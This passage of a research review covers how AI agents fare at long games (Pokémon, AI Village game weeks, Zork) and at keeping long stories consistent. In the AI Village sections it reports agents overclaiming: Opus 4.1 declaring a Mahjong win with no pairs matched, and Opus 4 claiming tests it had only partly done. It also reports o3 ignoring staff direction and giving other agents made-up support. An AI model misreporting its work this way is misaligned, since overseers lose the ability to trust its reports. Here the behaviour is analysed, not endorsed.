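The same readiness to move on also wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had become better at noticing that it was stuck than at working out why. A viewer noted that it left one dungeon after another when it met difficulty, including some it could have solved, and then had to travel back. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get Flash, an ability human players use to light up the dark tunnel. Claude didn't need Flash because the harness already marked the walkable squares. Leaving makes sense when what Claude needs is somewhere else, or when a fresh look is likely to help, as it did at the fourth gym. But leaving a boulder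 puzzle achieves little, because everything needed to solve it is already there.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky. Earlier models often used an ability called Dig to escape from caves when they got confused, which undid their progress. In one late run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered Mt. Moon, got lost and dug its way out more than 100 times. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn it, and later threw the item away to make room. A viewer thought Dig would have slowed it down in Victory Road but not stopped it, because it had good notes on the puzzles and could solve them again.

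### Problems with comparing the runs

Few models played the game more than a handful of times, and luck greatly affects the results. The time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag had no room for an item it needed. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a fair comparison would need at least ten complete playthroughs, which might take a year.

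The harness also changed between models, and nobody has reported running Opus 4.6 on the version that Opus 4.7 used. That version let the model press more buttons in a single step. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though its step count was lower. Not all the changes made the game easier, since Hershey had also removed the critic and several hints.

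Comparisons with people are also rough. Bradshaw wrote in March 2025 that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would, and that people finish the game in about 26 hours. In the comments on his post, Sam Marks recalled that at eight or nine he couldn't find the way out of the first room. Another reader pointed out that the 26-hour figure came from a website where keen players report their times, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

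Knowledge from walkthroughs is the hardest problem to remove. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a write-up of the project, reports that the early prompt told Claude not to trust its own knowledge. Models used such knowledge anyway. Gemini got out of one city quickly because it remembered that the exit was behind a tree on the east side, and later Claude models recalled roughly where the dungeon exits and important items were. This knowledge gives a model the outline of a plan, so success at Pokémon is weak evidence that it could form a plan in an unfamiliar game.

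The models' knowledge of the game makes their failures harder to excuse. All the models in *Research Notes* knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass outside the starting town. Yet when they saw his assistant in the laboratory, they often decided that he was Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the story continue. They gave more weight to a mistake in their recent context than to what they already knew.

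### Claude Fable 5 and the walkthrough in its memory

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* states that the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. If the run was as described, the best models no longer need overlays or route planners. Anthropic didn't publish the harness or the number of steps and attempts.

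In July, Qingze Hu tested the first part of the claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and received only a screenshot and its own notes each turn. The harness replaced older history with a summary every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. It had beaten several trainers on the next road when the run ended at turn 2,000.

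The run was too short to support Hu's view that finishing the game was a matter of budget. It ended before Mt. Moon, where earlier models had got stuck. Hu's figures also give very different estimates of how many turns the whole game would take. The in-game clock advanced by 19 minutes, and a person needs about 25 hours to finish, which implies roughly 158,000 turns. Hu's later estimate that the run had covered about 10% of the story implies 20,000.

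Fable 5's reasoning was more revealing than its score. The prompt told it to trust only the screen and its notes, but on turn 78 it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle, and that it would then have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The game didn't mention the parcel until 141 turns later, so Fable 5 must have been drawing on its training data. On a later road, it also recognised an opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team.

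For comparison, Hu ran the same model on *Pokémon Crystal*, also in Chinese. In 763 turns and three attempts, Fable 5 never got past the first road, which Hu attributed to a vaguer memory of that game. But Fable 5 knew which town it had to reach and that it could jump down ledges but not up them. It couldn't find the way through. Crystal was also made for an older console with coarser graphics, so the screen may have been harder to read. In August, Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026) reported that the model remembered Sapphire's story as well as FireRed's and played it faster. Sapphire came out for the same console as FireRed, so that result fits either explanation.

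*The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) then tested Fable 5 on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game whose translation came out only in January 2026, so the model is unlikely to have read a walkthrough of it. The harness and the 2,000-turn limit were the same as for FireRed.

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
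| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Text the model produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Without a walkthrough to draw on, Fable 5 made about a third as much progress and wrote 80% more. It still learned some rules by trial, such as which water it could cross, and won a rematch after planning for it in its notes. Hu points out that the fan game's maps are also harder, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the difference. The test also didn't remove all of Fable 5's prior knowledge. It already knew how Pokémon games work in general, and it remembered that a building in the fan game had password doors in FireRed.

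Fable 5's worst lapse began on turn 456, when it stood in front of a healing centre, described it as looking like a Pokémon Center and walked on. On turn 1,570 a character gave it a task at the Pokémon Center, and it went back to its starting base. It was still guessing where the centre might be on turn 1,968. Hu attributes the failure to difficulty turning pictures into a mental map, and rules out memory as the cause. But the harness had discarded the screenshot long before the task came up, so Fable 5 could have found the centre again only if it had written down the building's location. It had little reason to do that on turn 456, because it didn't need the centre yet.

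Hu plans to use official FireRed with a rearranged map, which would keep the graphics and rules the same but make the remembered routes wrong. If Fable 5 did nearly as well there as on the normal map, its memory of the route would matter less than the fan game suggests. If it kept walking to where a city used to be, that would show that it doesn't readily give up a remembered fact when the screen contradicts it.

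## Agents left to choose their own games

Hershey chose *Pokémon Red* for Claude and built tools for that game. In the AI Village, the agents get no game-specific tools. AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI can do, gives each agent its own Linux computer and a shared group chat. Staff set a goal, usually for a week, and then mostly leave the agents alone. Twice the goal was to play video games, and the agents had to choose which ones. An agent could fail by picking a game it couldn't play, or by not noticing that it had picked badly.

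In August 2025, seven agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as possible. Adam Binksmith, who helps run the project, reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* (2025) that they won none.

How the agents keep notes matters for several of these failures. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* (2026), the harness prompts each agent after about 40 actions to write down whatever it chooses to keep, and the agent then starts afresh with the updated notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent condenses them. The notes also carry over from one goal to the next.

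### GPT-5 and a board it couldn't see

GPT-5 chose Minesweeper a minute after the start and played no other game all week. In Minesweeper, a number on an uncovered square shows how many mines are next to it, and the player uses these numbers to work out which squares are safe. Summaries of GPT-5's reasoning showed that it wasn't seeing the board accurately, and Binksmith thought its moves were probably about as good as random. GPT-5 also spent a day and a half writing a scoreboard and trying to share it with the other agents.

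Poor perception explains the losses, because one misread number can lead to a mine, and small error rates compound over a whole board. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 kept playing Minesweeper. GPT-5 kept changing the zoom, so it may have partly recognised that it couldn't read the board, but switching games would have helped more. Claude Opus 4 also often misread the board when it played 2048, in which the player slides matching numbered tiles together to double them. Even random moves get quite far in 2048, and Opus 4 made a 256 tile, three doublings short of the goal.

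A standard rule of thumb shows how quickly a losing player should lose confidence. If the player starts out treating every possible chance of winning as equally likely, after n straight losses it should estimate its chance of winning the next game at 1/(n + 2), which is less than 5% after 20 losses. GPT-5 had a week of evidence and didn't act on it, which is a failure of self-assessment.

### o3 and the missing spreadsheet

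Before the game week, the agents had been on a "holiday" and had started a project on environmental data. Staff opened the week by telling them the holiday was over and they should update their notes. o3 added the new goal to its notes but kept the old tasks. On the first day, staff told it to follow the goal. It played 2048 for one session, said it would continue, and then went back to spreadsheets.

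o3 spent the rest of the week looking for an "environment matrix" file that it had supposedly worked on and that probably never existed. According to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), it scrolled through its browser history day after day and kept reporting that the file would appear within the next screen or two.

A larger context window would not fix this failure of state tracking. The notes contained the right goal, but they also listed abandoned work as still to do, and o3 kept treating that work as current.

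The old tasks may not be the whole explanation. Staff addressed their message about the holiday project to all the agents, and the others who had been there did start playing games. o3 had also strayed from its assigned task in other weeks. In a contest to run the most profitable online shop, it spent the first few days giving the other agents technical support, much of it made up, instead of opening a shop. Binksmith suspects that it is simply strongly drawn to spreadsheets. If o3 had still looked for a spreadsheet to work on after someone deleted the old tasks, the habit would be a more important cause than the notes.

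### Gemini's broken games

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem from GPT-5. It tried more than 19 free online games and quickly abandoned most of them after mistaking its own errors with the controls for bugs. For example, it would drag a block when the cursor wasn't on it and conclude that the game was broken. The agents in LongPuzzleBench also misidentified the cause of their failures, blaming missed clicks for boards they had lost through their own choices.

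AI Digest reports that Gemini asked for a human helper after 19 failures in a row. Even if half of all free online games were broken, the chance of picking 19 broken ones would be about one in 524,000. The failures therefore probably had a common cause, either in how Gemini was clicking or in its computer. Other agents were using similar computers to play 2048 without such trouble, so Gemini should have checked its own clicking first.

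Staff had instructed Gemini to assume operator error by default, and it did better for a while with this instruction at the top of its notes. As Gemini compressed and rewrote the notes, the instruction's meaning changed, and eventually the instruction disappeared. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the same process across the Village. After enough summaries, an agent still has its conclusions but has lost the doubts and reasons behind them.

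The lost instruction was probably not the main cause, because a later correction stayed in Gemini's notes and did not solve the problem. In December 2025 staff again told the agents that their problems were mainly user error, and Gemini recorded a dramatic retraction of its earlier bug reports. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) reports that it later quit a chess tournament over "game-breaking bugs". By June 2026 it believed that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. The other agents changed its mind in nine minutes, largely by persuading it to check whether its network worked. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) reports that a week later the correction was still in Gemini's notes, but Gemini had gone back to blaming bugs for its own misclicks.

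Gemini remembered that it had no adversary, but it didn't apply that lesson when its next explanation blamed something else. Poor self-assessment is therefore a better explanation than lost notes, though nobody has reported what happens when the original instruction stays in place permanently. In the prompts of Gemini models, staff do include a fixed reminder to look up an item's coordinates before clicking on it. This addresses the poor aim behind many of the supposed bugs, but Gemini was still misclicking in July 2026.

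Gemini's wide search found one suitable game, Progress Knight, in which the player advances mostly by waiting. Binksmith attributes this find to luck. Gemini had also tried Tetris, where it lost immediately because the harness allowed only one action every few seconds.

### A victory without a matching pair

Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears a pile of tiles by matching pairs, but it hadn't matched any. Binksmith found that the model had opened the game and clicked for a while on tiles that didn't match. It also reported significant progress in a strategy game when it had only reached the start of the tutorial.

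Misreading the screen may explain some claims of this kind. Claude Opus 4 announced a win at Minesweeper after flagging what it took to be all ten mines. It had flagged only four, and the counter it read as 000 showed 006. Binksmith adds that agents seem to imagine success much more often than failure, which suggests that poor vision isn't the only cause. But the game week is poor evidence of this pattern, because agents that won nothing had no wins to mistake for losses.

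In an earlier week, Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 tests that the agents had designed for themselves, though it had often done only a small part of the work, such as writing the script for a podcast without recording it. This case is clearer because a blurred number could not have caused the mistake. Binksmith leaves open whether the agents believe such claims. Kozobarich argues that agents lack reliable signals that a task is finished and invent their own, so they sometimes carry on too long and sometimes stop too early. That explanation fits the podcast better than Mahjong Solitaire, where Opus 4.1 should have known from the tiles still on the board that the game wasn't over.

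### The hardest game they could beat

Staff set a second game week ten months after the first. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.6 with twelve wins in four days, whereas seven agents had won nothing in five days during the first week. But much besides the models had changed between the two weeks.

| | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Seven, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Sixteen, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
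| Time | Five days of three hours | Four days of four hours |
| Goal | As many games as possible | The hardest game the agent could beat |
| Rules | Free online games, no cheating | No code, solvers or cheats |
| Typical choices | Minesweeper, 2048, Sudoku | Text adventures, dungeon games, card games, chess |
| Interface | Mostly pictures in a browser | Often text in a terminal |
| Practice | Came straight from another project | Some agents had played games the week before |

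The text interface may have helped as much as the newer models. An agent that reads a description and types a command can't misread a tile or click in the wrong place, so many of the failures of 2025 couldn't happen. The practice also matters because agents' notes carry over between goals. Staff said that many agents had used solvers the week before, so some may have started the June week with notes on the solvers' solutions.

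Sudoku offers the closest comparison. Opus 4.1 made many logic errors and never finished a puzzle, while Opus 4.6 reportedly solved two at different difficulty levels. However, AI Digest doesn't report whether the two models saw the puzzles in the same form. Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both weeks, but in June a real technical fault froze its computer for most of a day, and an administrator had to step in.

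Opus 4.6 began with *Suspended*, a text adventure about directing six robots that many players consider one of the hardest of its kind. By the second day it had given up and moved to Sudoku, then played *Infidel*, *Colossal Cave Adventure* and several other games. It won far more often after the change, but staff had asked for hard games, and its twelve wins include Hangman. Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than 13 wins at Hangman and an arithmetic game. AI Digest praises both models for switching to games that suited them. That would have been excellent play under the 2025 goal, but under the 2026 goal a single win over a strong opponent should count for more. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the chess program Stockfish at level 4, a setting that reduces its playing strength.

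GPT-5.1 spent the four days on the first floor of *Hack*, an early dungeon game, following the walls in search of the stairs down. This was a sensible way to begin, because *Hack* can hide doors until the player searches for them. But the game also creates a new dungeon each time, so restarting would probably have put the stairs somewhere easier to find. According to AI Village, when staff asked all the agents to help Gemini on the day before the game week, GPT-5.1 hesitated because it didn't want to lose its progress in a game. If that game was the same run of *Hack*, it had made very little progress.

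### Checking the twelve wins

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote AI Digest's account of the June week, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. The corresponding account of August 2025, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, contains serious ones. It lists three games as completed, but Binksmith's description contradicts all three claims. The Mahjong game had no matched pairs, the Minesweeper board had four of its ten mines flagged, and a game of 2048 had reached only 256. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably relied on the players' own announcements.

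The twelve wins of 2026 have some problems. AI Digest's account calls them "distinct", but they include two games of Mille Bornes and two of Sudoku, so they cover at most ten different games. They also include the detective game *Suspect*, although AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had "cracked" it the day before the game week began. Opus 4.6 may have won again, or both accounts may describe the same win. Sonnet 4.6 says a genuine bug stopped its progress in *Enchanter*, while noting that several other agents had blamed bugs for their own mistakes.

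AI Village's staff had not posted about the June game week on the project's blog by late July, so the wins remain unconfirmed there. Researchers can check them in the logs the project has released to them. Many text adventures print the score on request, and a log that ends with 400 points out of 400 in *Infidel* would be much harder to misread than a picture of tiles.

### Old adventures and remembered solutions

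Even confirmed wins might depend a lot on memory. *Infidel*, *Suspect* and *Hollywood Hijinx*, another game on the list, came from Infocom, a 1980s publisher of text adventures. Players have written walkthroughs of them for decades, so models could know the solutions much as they know the route through *Pokémon Red*.

In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps a model. The study used *Zork I*, Infocom's best-known game, in which the player explores an underground empire and brings treasures back to a trophy case. A script relayed text between the game and the model, so the test involved no images or clicking. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 at two thinking levels, and Gemini 3. Each played under a basic prompt, which did little more than identify the game as *Zork*, and under an advanced prompt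 based on the original manual. A run ended when the model died, gave up or reached 500 moves.

On average, the models earned less than 10% of the 350 available points. Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75. Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference, but with only five runs for each combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The number of runs is also unclear, because six set-ups, each run five times with each of two prompts, should give 60 runs, but Gerrits reports 40.

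In the transcripts, ChatGPT went back several times to a mailbox it had already emptied, although the whole game was still in its context. It also got stuck in long series of similar commands but never used the option to give up, which only Claude did. In one run, Claude kept following the steps of a plan after losing track of its purpose, which was to carry treasures up a narrow chimney to the trophy case. It dropped a painting and a bag so that it could fit through the chimney, reached the case with nothing to put in it, and went back down through a trap door that locked behind it.

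The low scores may not show how much the models had memorised about the game, because a model can remember facts without being able to use them. Gerrits takes the scores as a sign that the models had memorised little or nothing, but Claude wrote that the maze in *Zork I* has a specific solution, then explored it by trial and error. It dropped objects to mark its path, and in one run it left behind the lantern that it later needed in the dark.

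Only four months after the study, AI Digest reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored all 350 points. If that is accurate, Gerrits was too quick to suggest that larger models or more training would probably not fix the problem, though the two results aren't comparable. In the study, one death ended the run, while an agent in the Village could save its position, keep notes and play for days. Sonnet 4.6's score also came the day before staff banned code, after a week in which many agents had used solvers.

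A game with no published solution is a better test. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (derekjames, 2026) describes a ten-room text adventure written from scratch, in which the player has to find three keys. The main obstacle is a rotating room whose openings must line up with the neighbouring doors. In June 2026, models up to Claude Opus 4.8 struggled badly with that puzzle, while the older Opus 4.6 was supposedly finishing one Infocom game after another. This may be because the Infocom games have published solutions, or because the rotating room is an unusually difficult spatial puzzle. Claude Opus 5 later became the first model to finish the game, according to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026), and it couldn't have relied on memory because no walkthrough existed.

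Another approach is to give models the help that a walkthrough would provide and measure how much they improve. *TextQuests* (2025) does this for 25 Infocom games by putting the official hint booklets in the model's context. Epoch AI tried something similar with the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, giving Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all the advice that an experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than they had after ten playthroughs with their own notes. They still finished far below an expert's 20, so a half-remembered walkthrough is unlikely to get an agent through a long game unless the agent can also keep track of where it is.

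## Keeping facts straight in long stories

*Zork I* keeps track of where the player left the lantern, even if the player forgets. When a language model writes a story, no program keeps such a record. The model has to work out from the text so far where everything is, and nothing stops it from contradicting an earlier sentence. Writing also doesn't involve screenshots or clicking, so poor perception can't explain the mistakes.

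### Slips in short scenes

Sotala's essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes mistakes that Claude made while he was writing fiction with it in early 2025. In one scene, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item in the pocket. Later, Claude had her touch the item as if she still had it with her. Claude had lost track of where the item was, much as it lost track of pieces in the sliding puzzle.

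In other mistakes, Claude followed a general pattern instead of a fact about one character. Sotala set a story on a planet where people live for hundreds or thousands of years, then wrote a scene about someone in their teens or early twenties. Claude repeatedly gave the character "decades" or "centuries" of experience. In another story, a character was socially oblivious and didn't know that this was unusual. Sotala had discussed this with Claude several times, but Claude still wrote the character as surprised when she met someone who behaved the same way.

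Claude also suggested plots that made little sense, even though they didn't contradict anything in the story. Sotala asked for a mission in which two federal agents investigate a haunted hospital, and mentioned that they were law enforcement. Claude proposed that they pose as health and safety inspectors to reach restricted areas, although they could have used their own authority. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude agreed at once.

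Claude made these mistakes well before its context window was full. When it first got the young character's experience wrong, the conversation was about 5,000 tokens long, and the character's age had been stated only about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) earlier. The age was still in Claude's input, but Claude didn't use it. A commenter on the essay estimated that models of the time could sometimes handle 100,000 to 200,000 tokens reasonably well.

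A story about a child of two or three gives the clearest sign that Claude had the knowledge it needed. Sotala asked how such a child would think and behave, then guided Claude in writing the character, but the child came out far too self-aware. In a new conversation, Claude judged from the scenes that the child was between four and seven. When Sotala asked for a rewrite with thoughts better suited to the child's age, Claude did this easily.

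A general question beforehand was enough to get Claude to use the right method on the sliding puzzle, but not here. Claude did well only once it had a draft to correct. Sotala suspects that Claude draws on habits from other fiction, which seldom portrays a toddler's mind accurately, and that it does so less when rewriting than when writing a new story. But Claude didn't have to find the fault itself, because Sotala told it what was wrong when he asked for the rewrite.

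### Contradictions in 9,000-word stories

These are one user's anecdotes, and Sotala didn't count the scenes that Claude got right. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. They gave 21 writing systems, none newer than 2025, the same 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, then searched each story for contradictions and had to quote both conflicting passages. The table shows the errors it reported per 10,000 words for five of the systems, with the two most common categories.

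| Model | Average length in words | All errors | Facts and details | Timeline and plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Doubao 1.6 Thinking | 3,713 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Errors of fact and detail include changed names, numbers and appearances. Timeline and plot errors include impossible dates, effects without causes, and plot threads that a story drops. For most models, contradictions about characters or the rules of the story's world were rarer, as were lapses in style. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. Models also made more errors when they invented a story from a brief idea than when they continued, expanded or completed one.

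The facts that models later contradicted usually appeared 15% to 30% of the way through a story. Li, Guo and colleagues report that the contradictions clustered between 40% and 60%, though the average positions they give for most of the common types are slightly lower, from 34% to 49%. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of a story's length after the original fact, and contradictions about dates came 30% after. In a 9,000-word story, 30% is about 2,700 words, a small fraction of what current models' context windows can hold. Point-of-view errors came much sooner, after about 5%.

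If each contradiction paired two random points in a story, the later point would fall two-thirds of the way through on average. The actual contradictions came earlier. Models may really be most likely to contradict themselves in the middle of a story, perhaps because endings introduce fewer new details, or o4-mini may have searched the later parts less thoroughly.

The team also tested whether models are less certain when they make a mistake. For two Qwen models, they calculated the entropy of each next-token prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Passages with errors had 12% higher entropy than the whole text for the larger model and 19% higher for the smaller one. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly", but this is too strong because names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even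 when a model gets them right, and many contradictions involve them. They would have to compare wrong names and dates with correct ones to show that the uncertainty comes from the mistake.

### What automatic judges miss

Li, Guo and colleagues tested o4-mini on 200 stories in which they had planted 1,000 errors. It found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer errors, an average of 14% according to the paper's table or 17% according to its text.

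The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, or about five minutes per story if they worked eight-hour days, so their results don't show that careful readers miss most contradictions. The test also compared people and o4-mini against a list of planted errors, so it can't show how much they agree on errors that models make on their own.

The error count also depends heavily on which model does the judging. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed the benchmark's original method and found about 1.1 errors per 10,000 words in 20 stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with new instructions, and found 6.2 on a comparable count for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wan and Chen's stories were about twice as long, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold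 difference. In one of their checks, changing how they marked the chapters for the judge nearly tripled the number of reported errors. Error rates are therefore comparable only within a study, and GPT-5's 0.11 is not evidence that it wrote more consistently than the 2026 models.

Wan and Chen tested their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on much longer texts by planting 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of up to about 100,000 words. It reported every pair, including some separated by almost the whole story. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. However, the planted statements were conspicuous, and real contradictions are often subtler. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 6 of 24 consistent pairs, and it filed each planted contradiction under about four types of error on average. Eight reported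 contradictions may therefore represent far fewer separate mistakes.

### Summaries and fact sheets

Wan and Chen's main experiment tested whether better records reduce contradictions. Two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote stories of four lengths chapter by chapter, each from a fixed outline. In one version, the model worked from the outline and a summary of the story so far, and rewrote the summary after every chapter. In the other, it worked from the same outline and a fact sheet with three parts: the current state of each character, past events that might matter later, and promises the story still had to keep. It could change one entry without changing the rest, and could search, reread or correct earlier chapters.

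The judge reads the whole story but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. The exception is abandoned plot threads, which it looks for throughout. Wan and Chen made this change because a judge that had to list every error in a very long story reported too few. The table shows how many contradictions the judge reported per 10,000 words.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, fact sheet | Luna, summary | Luna, fact sheet |
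|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The fact sheet made no real difference to Luna at 10,000 words, apparently because a summary was enough to keep track of the facts at that length. In longer stories, the sheet helped both models. The outline and the writing model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that poor state tracking causes some of the contradictions.

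One of Luna's longest stories shows how a summary goes wrong. In it, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. Dr Vale gives her birth year as 1961 in one chapter. A later summary gives it as "approximately 1963", and near the end it becomes 6 February 1963. Another character's birthday changes from 14 March to 17 October in the same way. Luna changed the dates while rewriting the summary, which by then was more than 4,000 words long and had room for both.

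The fact sheet has the opposite weakness, because it preserves wrong facts as reliably as right ones. In a horror story, Luna introduced Bishop Armitage and four chapters later called him Bishop Haldane. The new name went into the fact sheet, and every later mention of the bishop used it. The version of the story with a summary kept one name throughout, and the judge reported 6 contradictions in it, compared with 15 in the version that changed the name. Agents playing *Pokémon Red* preserved false beliefs in their notes in the same way.

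The fact sheet accounted for only part of the system's benefit. Wan and Chen tested DeepSeek on 20,000-word stories with parts of the system removed. Contradictions rose from 8.4 to 9.4 per 10,000 words when they removed the fact sheet, and to 9.8 when they instead removed the tools for searching, rereading and correcting chapters. Access to the exact earlier wording seems to matter at least as much as a good record of it.

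Neither version gave the model the whole story so far, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro could read 100,000 words at once when it acted as judge. An important comparison would be a version that keeps every earlier chapter in the model's context. If the model still made as many mistakes, it would be failing to use the facts rather than losing them.

Stories that a model writes in a single response are already a short version of this test, because all the earlier text stays in the model's context. In 10,000-word stories written this way, DeepSeek made 9.3 reported contradictions per 10,000 words and Luna made 8.0. Claude also had all the earlier text in its context when it forgot the young character's age.

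### Outlines and broken promises

The same stories offer a rough test of planning. If models contradicted themselves mainly because they didn't know where the story was going, an outline should greatly reduce the contradictions. With an outline and a summary, DeepSeek's contradiction rate at 10,000 words was 9.2, almost the same as without either. Luna's fell from 8.0 to 6.7.

The models with an outline could no longer see their earlier chapters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outline. The outline might have prevented some contradictions while the loss of the text caused others. None of these studies tested a model that had both an outline and everything it had written.

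Outlines helped more clearly with length. When the models had to write 10,000 words in one response, only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts and 74% of Luna's came within a fifth of the target. Both models could reach 100,000 words when they wrote chapter by chapter from an outline and a program rejected chapters of the wrong length.

Unresolved plot threads are probably a better sign of weak planning than changed birth dates. At 100,000 words, they were the most common type of error in Luna's stories. The fact sheet listed every unresolved thread, but it barely reduced Luna's rate of these errors, from 1.94 to 1.90 per 10,000 words. DeepSeek's rate fell from 1.18 to 0.85. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because the judge counts abandoned threads across the whole story, but the count is divided by the length of only the last few chapters.

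When the longest stories ended, the models' own lists still held about nine unkept promises on average. Forgetting can't explain this, since the model had the list as it wrote each chapter. Some of the promises may have been deliberate loose ends. The rest went unkept either because the model didn't make room for them or because the fixed outline prevented it from doing so. Letting the model revise the outline as promises accumulated would show which was the bigger problem.

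### Rereading and repair

A contradiction in a story is usually easy to fix once someone notices it. Unlike a player who has filled the last hole in Bolt Unscrew, a writer can go back and change the bishop's name. The models in Wan and Chen's study could correct earlier chapters but did so only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story. Luna almost never searched its earlier text, even at 100,000 words.

Models of early 2025 struggled to find contradictions without a hint. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested this in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, using short stories written by people. They chose a fact from the opening of a story, had a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and then joined the original opening to the rewritten middle and end. At least three people checked each result, and the team kept about 70%. The models being tested had to say whether each story contained a continuity error,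 a statement that conflicts with what the rest of the story and ordinary background knowledge imply.

On a set of fairy tales averaging 2,700 words, almost all the models did little better than guessing. Rereading would have helped them little unless someone also told them where to look. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect score on planted contradictions suggests that newer models are much better at this, but its task was easier. The planted statements contradicted each other outright, while the altered fairy tales often require the reader to work out what a fact implies.

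Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on stories that models had rewritten. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in modern retellings. Some of the extra plot holes in the summaries may not be contradictions, since a summary can leave out the passage that explains an event.

A program can also make a model check its work as it writes. In ConWriter, the model writes one scene at a time. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene has to change and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against the list and has the model rewrite only the faulty sentences. If the scene still fails after several attempts, the system rejects it.

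Li, Yang and colleagues report that ConWriter greatly reduced errors in stories with a target of 3,000 words. With GPT-5, errors fell from 0.31 to 0.07 per 10,000 words. But each result rests on only 20 stories, and the published averages for GPT-5 imply a total of about two reported errors without ConWriter and one with it. For Qwen3.5-Plus, they imply one error in each case, and the rate fell by 79% only because the ConWriter story containing the error was much longer. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing, since errors fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. However, ConWriter supplied better records as well as checks and repairs, so this result doesn't show whether rereading caused the gain.

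The toddler story is the most direct example of a model recognising a fault in its own writing, but it is only one case. A better experiment would be to give a model its finished stories in a new conversation and ask it to list the contradictions, without saying whether there were any. People would then check the list. Errors the model found would show that it had the knowledge but didn't use it while writing.

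### Training without a referee

In a game, a bad move often has a visible result, such as a tile that won't slide. When a writer accidentally changes a character's name, nothing happens to reveal the mistake, and it becomes part of the story that later chapters build on.

Developers have the same difficulty when they train models. They can generate endless mathematics problems and check the answers automatically, but they can't automatically check whether a scene is good. Even a contradiction may be deliberate, because a character may be lying or the author may be preparing a surprise. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions from errors.

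Automatic quality scores don't distinguish well between good stories. In Wan and Chen's comparison of summaries and fact sheets, the average scores at every length fell between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10. The study had no human readers, so a story with few contradictions and a high score might still be dull.

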